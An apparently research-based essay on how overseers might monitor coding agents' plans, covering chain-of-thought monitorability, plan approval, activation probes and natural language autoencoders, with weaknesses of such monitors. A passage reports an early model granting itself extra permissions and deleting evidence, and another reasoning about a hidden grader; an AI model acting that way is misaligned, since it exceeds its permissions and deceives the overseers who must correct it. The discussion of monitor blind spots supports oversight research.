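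In a November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect, and later stages of training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable.

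A model that solves a problem silently isn't necessarily hiding anything. An experienced programmer also writes a running total without thinking aloud, because the knowledge is tacit. But the effect on a reviewer may be similar to concealment. If a model can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, it could plausibly choose between a running total and a stored list, or assume that the input is never empty, without leaving any trace of the decision. This is only an extrapolation from mathematics to software engineering.

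A reviewer can still read the plan, since the agent has to write it for the user, but can't count on the agent's reasoning to supply what the plan leaves out. So the agent should state its assumptions in the plan, and if no doubts appear in its reasoning, the reviewer shouldn't conclude that it had none.

### Arranging a plan by goals

Research on programmers suggests a different layout for the plan. A coding agent could list each goal with its programming plan, and each plan would have slots to fill, like the frames from the 1980s. Here is the earlier plan for the averaging program in that layout.

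| Goal | Why it is there | Programming plan | What the plan needs | How the program meets the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the numbers | User's request | Running total | Leave out 99999 | Loop stops at 99999 |
| Count the numbers | To calculate the average | Counter | Leave out 99999 | Loop stops at 99999 |
| Calculate the average | User's request | Total divided by count | Count above zero | *(blank)* |
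| Keep a record | *(blank)* | Append to a file | Permission to write | *(blank)* |

The blank in the third row marks the missing guard, and the blank in the second column marks the unrequested goal. The four-step version had both problems, but a reader had to notice that something was absent or unnecessary. An empty cell might be harder to overlook, even for experts who expect the guard to be there.

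The assertion study gives this idea some support. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they judged five functions' assertions. Many compared the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. For four of the five assertions that people had judged most accurately in the main experiment, every programmer did this at least once. When programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. The comparison method may not explain the accuracy, because these assertions may have been simpler. But a table of goals would allow the same kind of comparison for a plan.

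The obvious weakness is that the agent fills in the table. If it omits the need for a nonzero count before division, the reviewer won't see a blank. The software could supply the needs instead, from a library of common programming plans in which every division comes with a check for zero. It could also require the agent to link each goal to the words in the request that justify it. Neither measure would catch every bug. The one in Soloway's corrected rainfall program came from the interaction of two loops, so each row of the table could have looked complete.

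No study described here has tested this layout, so its benefit is an inference. A fair test would give programmers the same plans either as ordinary steps or arranged by goals. Some plans would have a guard removed, and others would have an unrequested goal added, but most should be sound, as they presumably would be in real work. The researchers would record how many flaws the programmers found, how many sound plans they wrongly rejected, and how long they took.

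The experiment would also need a third group that sees the ordinary steps plus a list of the same needs. Otherwise, it couldn't show whether an improvement came from the layout or from the extra information. If people with the table found more flaws only because they rejected more plans of every kind, the layout would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

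### Approving a changed plan

Even a careful review doesn't cover later changes to the plan. Experienced designers change their plans when they discover new requirements, and a coding agent may learn a lot about a project after it starts editing. In Claude Code, approval ends plan mode, and a user who wants the agent to plan again has to switch the mode back on. Anthropic also lets users approve every edit, but a reviewer could approve twenty reasonable edits without realizing that the plan has changed and that together they achieve a different goal.

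It therefore seems reasonable to require new approval when a plan changes in an important way, though this too is an inference from the research on programmers. If every small revision needed approval, users would probably approve them automatically, like the developer who kept pressing Enter. The agent could instead need new approval when it adds a goal, drops a guard, changes a file outside the approved list or is about to do something irreversible. Replacing a running total with a stored list wouldn't normally need it.

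Software can easily detect some of these changes, for example by comparing a file's name with the approved list before allowing an edit. A dropped guard is harder to catch because the agent takes no action to leave it out. The reviewer could attach a test to the approval, such as one that enters 99999 as the first input and expects a message instead of a crash. That test would catch the omission only after the agent had written the code, which is fine for an averaging program but too late for a command that deletes customer records.

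The agent should also have to explain the change. If it proposes to use an existing averaging function instead of writing a loop, the reviewer needs to see which parts of the old plan the function would replace and whether it handles empty input.

Researchers could test whether renewed approval helps by giving agents tasks in which the original plan stops working partway through. In some runs the agent would find a harmless shortcut, and in others the easiest alternative would remove a safeguard or affect files outside the task. The agent would ask one group of reviewers to approve only the first plan, a second group to approve important changes as well, and a third to approve every change. Researchers should compare how many harmful changes each group stopped and how much time the interruptions took. They should also measure whether reviewers spent less time on each request as the session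 went on, because the third group might see every harmful change and still approve most of them.

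## Reading an agent's plan from its activations before it acts

A written plan contains only what the agent put into words. The agent's activations might reveal more, such as whether it will check for a zero divisor when the plan mentions only the division. Nobody seems to have built a detector that reads programming plans from a coding agent's activations before its first edit, so the design below is a proposal.

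### What the detector would need

The detector would need labeled examples. Researchers could run an agent many times on each of several hundred tasks, then ask programmers to list the goals that each finished program achieves and the programming plan it uses for each goal. In the averaging program, one goal is to find the sum, and the plan for it might be a running total or a stored list. The programmers should also label missing pieces, such as a division without a guard. They should label a missing guard only where the input could be empty, or the detector would learn to flag harmless code.

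The programmers in Robertson and Yu's study mostly agreed on the parts of a program, but they didn't always divide it the way the researchers had. In two programs, many treated getting the input and acting on it as one part. In three, they marked off a "Quit" section that the researchers hadn't predicted. Labelers should therefore be free to merge parts and add new ones, and at least two people should label each program.

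Goals are harder to label than plans because code shows what an agent did but not why. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grid-world tests, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it nearly always reached its real goal too. It may have briefly adopted the key as a goal or just wandered toward it, and we can't tell which from its route. A label like "writes each number to history.log" avoids this problem because it describes an effect that anyone can check.

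Researchers would then compare runs of the same task that ended with different plans, so that the detector couldn't score well just by recognizing hard tasks.

Researchers would record activations at several points before the first edit, including the end of the user's request and the moment before the agent writes its plan. A single recording might miss the plan or capture it only briefly. The most informative recordings would come before the agent has mentioned its choice.

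Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a declared plan affects a model's activations. They asked an agent in the ALFWorld household to state a plan before its second action. They then replayed the same run with the request and the plan removed, and compared the two sets of activations just before each later action:

contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The contrast is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller, exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

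The drop in Llama suggests that a detector tested only right after the agent writes its plan could look better than it would a few steps later. The drop doesn't establish that the model no longer represents its plan, because the two histories differ in length as well as content, and the agent's later text may repeat parts of the plan in both.

Finally, the detector should be compared with a strong baseline that reads only the text. Researchers could train a language model on the same labels and give it the trajectory up to the same token. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) examined 7,616 decisions and found that recent tool outputs were the main guide to a coding agent's next action. Most of the files and other objects that agents turned to next had already appeared in the record. A model without access to the agent's activations could therefore predict, for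 example, that an agent that has just opened average.py will edit it.

### Memory needs before an action

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) comes close to this design, although it looked for something simpler than a programming plan. Long runs eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many agents summarize their older history and retrieve details later if they need them. The study tested whether a model's activations reveal the need to summarize or retrieve before the agent acts.

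The researchers collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs. A language model labeled the points where the agent needed to compress its history or recall something that had dropped out of it. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token before each action. They kept all runs of the same question together when splitting the data for training and testing.

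The table shows the AUC for the probes and for several predictors that didn't use activations. "Recent text" means the agent's last two exchanges with its tools. The probe for recent text also used the task instructions and was a slightly different type.

| Information used | Need to compress | Need to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of history and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same, plus the last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
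| Words in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Numerical summary of the recent text's meaning | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Activations, recent text | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Activations, full history | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The recall result is more impressive because the activations predicted fairly well whether the agent needs an old detail, which the length of the history barely predicts. For compression, length alone did nearly as well as the activations, and its score varied across the five splits of the data by almost as much as the difference between the two scores.

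The text controls are weaker than the proposed competitor because they used crude methods such as word counts, and none was a language model trained to read the whole trajectory. A language model also produced the labels, so they reflect an outside judgment of what the agent needed, not what it was about to do. Wang and colleagues describe their results as predictive and don't claim that the agent uses these signals.

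The signals are still useful. In a later test, Qwen3.5-9B read the runs of other agents, and its activations determined when to compress their histories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 260 tasks, this cut the text processed by 73%, while the average score fell from 69.9 to 69.4. The activations came from the model reading the runs, not the agent doing the work. This helps an overseer who can't see inside a commercial model, but it also means that the signal was in the text, where a capable reader could find it.

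### Does it have to be the agent's own activations?

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked models to judge who was in the wrong in an anecdote, with and without a hint from the user about the answer. A monitor then had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the model had answered, so it could use all of the model's earlier computations without affecting them.

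The researchers also trained monitors on altered copies of each conversation. One copy paraphrased the user's message, another pasted the whole exchange into a single message, and a third added an instruction identifying the conversation as a replay. The model processed each copy afresh, so these monitors had no access to the computation that produced the original answer.

For Qwen3-14B, the monitor with the original computation had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for both the pasted and replayed copies and 0.88 for the paraphrase. Across all models and tasks, the original computation improved on the best copy by at most 0.014. It often helped more when the paraphrase had changed whether the hint mattered, which suggests that the original activations are most useful when behavior depends on exact wording.

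The same comparison should apply to a plan detector. If a second copy of the model can predict the missing guard equally well from the transcript, the overseer doesn't need to read the running agent's activations.

Other comparisons have also favored text. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the task was to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. Three tools that read activations gave no improvement over a predictor given only the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning them. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes results from comparing probes with text monitors as mixed.

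One explanation for this pattern is that activations help mainly when the transcript lacks the answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formally defines a monitor so that reading activations can improve on reading the transcript only by adding information the transcript doesn't contain, such as a secret the model learned in training. A coding agent's habit of leaving out guards also comes from training, so a single transcript might not reveal it. But someone who had seen a hundred of the agent's programs would know about the habit, so the text-only monitor used for comparison should have access to the agent's earlier work.

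### Tests based on research with programmers

A detector could beat the text-only competitor without reading anything like a programming plan. The research on programmers suggests four further tests.

| What researchers found in programmers | What the detector should do |
|---|---|
| They recognized the same plan in different stories and languages | Work on a new story and a new language without retraining |
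| Experts could combine several plans in one loop | Report each plan separately |
| Students began with stored plans only after they had learned them | Detect a plan earlier on familiar problems |
| Experts wrote the usual line where it was wrong | Find a representation that changes the code when altered |

For the first test, researchers could train the detector on Python programs that average temperatures and try it on Java programs that average rainfall. They would have to label the Java programs separately, because the language may affect the choice of plan. Python makes it easy to store numbers in a list and add them up afterward, so a Python programmer may have less reason to keep a running total.

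The test of familiarity is the hardest to make fair, because familiar problems tend to be easier and the detector's training data will include more examples of them. Rist used matched problems and followed the same students as they learned. Researchers can get closer to this design by following one model through training than by comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems. They could record the model's activations on problems that require an unusual plan, train the model on other programs that use that plan, and then repeat the original problems. They would need to fit a new detector after the training, since the activations will have changed. If the model now retrieves the plan, the new detector should find it earlier in the run.

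The last row applies the causal standard from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to a whole programming plan. Game-playing research offers a precedent. Bush and colleagues found internal plans in an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle and changed its behavior by altering them, according to a summary in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). Silva and colleagues cite another study of such a puzzle, in which the agent's activations encoded planned moves up to roughly 50 steps ahead. The labels are exact because a puzzle has only a few possible moves, whereas software engineering has no comparably exact labels.

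### Separating the total from the count

The averaging program is a good case for the test of merged plans because the running total and the counter share a loop. A detector trained only on averaging programs couldn't learn to tell them apart, since nearly every example would contain both. The training set also needs programs that use one without the other:

| Request, with 99999 as the stop value | Running total | Counter |
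|---|---|---|
| Print the total | Yes | No |
| Print how many numbers there were | No | Yes |
| Print the largest number | No | No |
| Print the average | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could train a detector on the first three kinds of request and test it on the fourth. A detector that had learned only to recognize a loop ending at 99999 would give all four the same score. But even a perfect result wouldn't show that the activations add any information, because the answer can be inferred from the wording of each request.

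The second stage therefore uses a single request, for the average, and looks at different ways of carrying it out. The agent can count the numbers with a counter, or it can store them in a list and take its length. Suppose it uses a counter in 70 of 100 attempts and a list in the other 30. Pairing each counter attempt with each list attempt gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. If the text-only competitor ranks 1,260 pairs correctly before the first edit, its AUC is 0.60. If the detector ranks 1,680 correctly, its AUC is 0.80, and the activations have provided information that the competitor couldn't get from the text.

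In the third stage, the researchers alter the representation of the counter toward the one for a list, but leave the running total alone. The program should come out like this:

```
total = 0
numbers = []
number = int(input())
while number != 99999:
    total = total + number
    numbers.append(number)
    number = int(input())
if len(numbers) > 0:
    print(total / len(numbers))
else:
    print("No numbers to average")
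```

Given 4, 8 and 99999, the program still prints 6.0. Every line that involved the counter has changed, the running total is intact, and the guard now checks the list. The program is odd, because someone who stores all the numbers doesn't need a running total. That makes it a good test, since an agent merely following common patterns would be unlikely to write it.

If the running total disappears too, the researchers have probably altered a general preference for lists. As in the earlier experiments, they should also try a random change of the same size, and they should force the same neutral opening in both conditions in case the model has planned only its first line.

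### Where the comparison with people may fail

A model may do poorly on these tests and still be predictable. An expert who has written hundreds of averaging programs may no longer think of the sum and the count as separate plans, and a model has probably been trained on many more such programs than any person has seen. If the model stores the whole program as one unit, the detector won't be able to separate its parts. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the program will include a guard.

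The labels could also hide the problem, because they reflect how people divide programs. A model might have dozens of overlapping versions of a running total, with no clear boundaries between them. A detector trained to separate running totals from everything else might still be right most of the time without matching any division the model uses.

Programmers and models also differ in memory. Experienced programmers may write down fragments because their working memory fills up, but a model can reread its whole input at every step, so it may not need to carry a plan in its activations. It could instead work out the next part again whenever it needs it. A detector would then find little before the first edit, even if the agent went on to write a well-organized program.

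When software compresses an agent's history, the agent loses access to old text, but the plan doesn't seem to be the most important part of what it loses. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta found that Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of household tasks with its full history and 22.0% when the software kept only the original instructions and the latest messages. Keeping the written plan as well didn't help (20.7%). These figures have no error estimates because the researchers didn't keep records of individual runs. But the size of the drop suggests that the agent depended heavily on what it had seen and done, which a detector trained only on plans would miss.

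Success in the tests with new stories and languages, and against the text-only competitor, would matter to an overseer regardless of how the model works. The tests of separating merged plans and finding familiar plans earlier would instead show how closely a model's planning resembles a programmer's.

### How many bad plans would it catch?

Even a detector that passed every test could produce mostly false alarms, because bad plans are presumably rare. No one has measured a plan detector's error rate, but the probes that predict whether code will pass its tests give a rough idea of what is possible. For one of Silva and colleagues' models, the AUC was about 0.77 for the current code and 0.55 for the code 25 steps later.

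Converting these AUCs into a number of bad plans caught requires an assumption. Suppose that the scores for good and bad plans both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, and that the curve for bad plans is shifted upward by *d* standard deviations. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve below x, and let *z* be its inverse. Then:

```
d      = √2 × z(AUC)
caught = Φ(d − z(0.90))
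```

The 0.90 means the alarm threshold is set so that 90% of good plans fall below it and the other 10% trigger false alarms. For an AUC of 0.77, *d* is about 1.04 and *z*(0.90) is about 1.28, so the detector flags Φ(−0.24), or 41%, of the bad plans. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 plans, 10 of them bad. The last row is a hypothetical detector much better than either probe.

| AUC | Share of bad plans caught | Bad plans caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
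|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% | About 1 | 99 |
| 0.77 | 41% | About 4 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 8 or 9 | 99 |

With a detector whose AUC is 0.77, a reviewer would investigate about 103 alarms to find 4 of the 10 bad plans. A detector with an AUC of 0.55 would do little better than picking 10% of the plans at random, which would catch 1 bad plan on average. If the threshold were stricter, so that only 1% of good plans set off false alarms, the detector with an AUC of 0.77 would raise about 10 false alarms but catch only 1 of the 10 bad plans.

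These figures assume one check per plan. If an agent ran for 52 steps and the detector had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm at each step, more than 99% of harmless runs would trigger at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because scores from neighboring steps are correlated, but researchers should measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

The more serious problem is that these probes predicted test results, not harm. A program that writes an unrequested log file can pass every test, and so can an averaging program that crashes on empty input if no test covers that case. Most code that fails its tests is harmless and doesn't work yet. The calculation shows what AUCs of this size would mean for an overseer, but a detector of harmful plans could do better or worse. The 0.77 also describes code that already exists, so it is an optimistic estimate for a check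 made before the first edit.

### Activation monitors alongside running models

Some developers already have monitors that check for harm directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic technique into safety monitors. A major advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model already computes.

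Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The monitor has only about 350,000 trainable parameters and updates its score at every token. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so the score can reflect earlier messages. The researchers trained it on more than a million labeled pieces of agent runs.

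Each piece contained one request, action or explanation. Labeling these pieces is more precise than labeling whole conversations, in which a harmful request may lead to a harmless refusal. A piece could include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm during the reasoning would count as correct. A plan detector would need labels like these to raise an alarm before the agent acts.

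The researchers set the activation monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. It then detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new runs, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the activation monitor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%, but it needed an extra graphics processor.

This result is much stronger than that of any probe for future code, but the task is also easier in some ways. A request to steal passwords is harmful as soon as the user makes it, and the monitor can detect that without predicting anything. The comparison with Kimi K3 also doesn't show that the activations contained information missing from the text. Language models produced the labels by reading the conversations, and the probe learned from a million of those labels.

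False alarms would still outnumber correct ones if misuse were rare. If 10 of 1,000 cases were harmful, a monitor that caught 93% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would catch about 9 and raise about 50 false alarms. This estimate is approximate because Alfano and colleagues measured the two rates on different units (pieces and whole conversations).

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents another open-source library that makes it easier to attach such monitors to running models. It can run a probe in two ways. In one, the model waits for the probe, which can stop a request before the next token. In the other, the probe runs separately and doesn't delay the response. Only the first can guarantee a check before an agent acts. The user also has to decide what happens if the probe takes too long. Letting the agent continue keeps the service running but could let a dangerous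 command through unchecked.

### Tools that describe activations in words

All these monitors detect something that researchers have labeled in advance. An overseer might prefer to ask what the agent is planning and get an answer in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations and a question about them as input. The overseer could give such a model the activations from just before the first edit and ask, "Will the program check for empty input?"

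A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without being given a question about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, one model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

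Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that auditors commonly use these tools before a model is released. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The tools' output for its activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, auditors also used the tools to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. These findings concern unstated purposes, which an overseer would most want a plan detector to identify, but auditors made them by investigating particular cases rather than screening every action.

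One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to checking for a programming plan. Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and the researchers checked whether the description of its activations mentioned a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formula. But they checked only whether the technique was plausible for that problem and answer, so the model might have used another one. Scores on this test also fell with longer training, even as the reconstructions of the activations improved, so better reconstruction can come with descriptions that reveal less about the method.

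Qwen3-8B identified a book's historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from a passage of the book, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate reading only the passage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on simple factual questions, a model given only the input text matched or outperformed tools that describe activations. An overseer with a stronger model than the one under inspection might learn more by having the stronger model read the trajectory than by relying on these descriptions.

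*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions from natural language autoencoders also include false claims about the text a model has read, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by adding a short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

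Even an accurate description may not identify what causes a model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* tested these descriptions on edits that changed a model's behavior, and only 0.6% of the descriptions explicitly stated the cause. A description could mention both "running total" and "list" just before the agent writes a program, leaving the overseer to guess which one the agent will use.

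Describing the activations at every token of a long run also takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well when a model was inventing information over a whole passage, but badly when a secret word showed up clearly at only one point. If an agent's choice of plan shows up only briefly in its activations, averaging could erase it.

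The verbalizer might also report a guard that the agent won't write, because programs like this usually have one. It often starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it has learned the same patterns of what normally comes next. Researchers could check for this by collecting runs of the averaging task in which the agent did and didn't write the guard, and querying the verbalizer before the first edit in each run. If it reports a guard equally often in both groups, its reports are based on what such programs usually contain rather than on the agent's plan.
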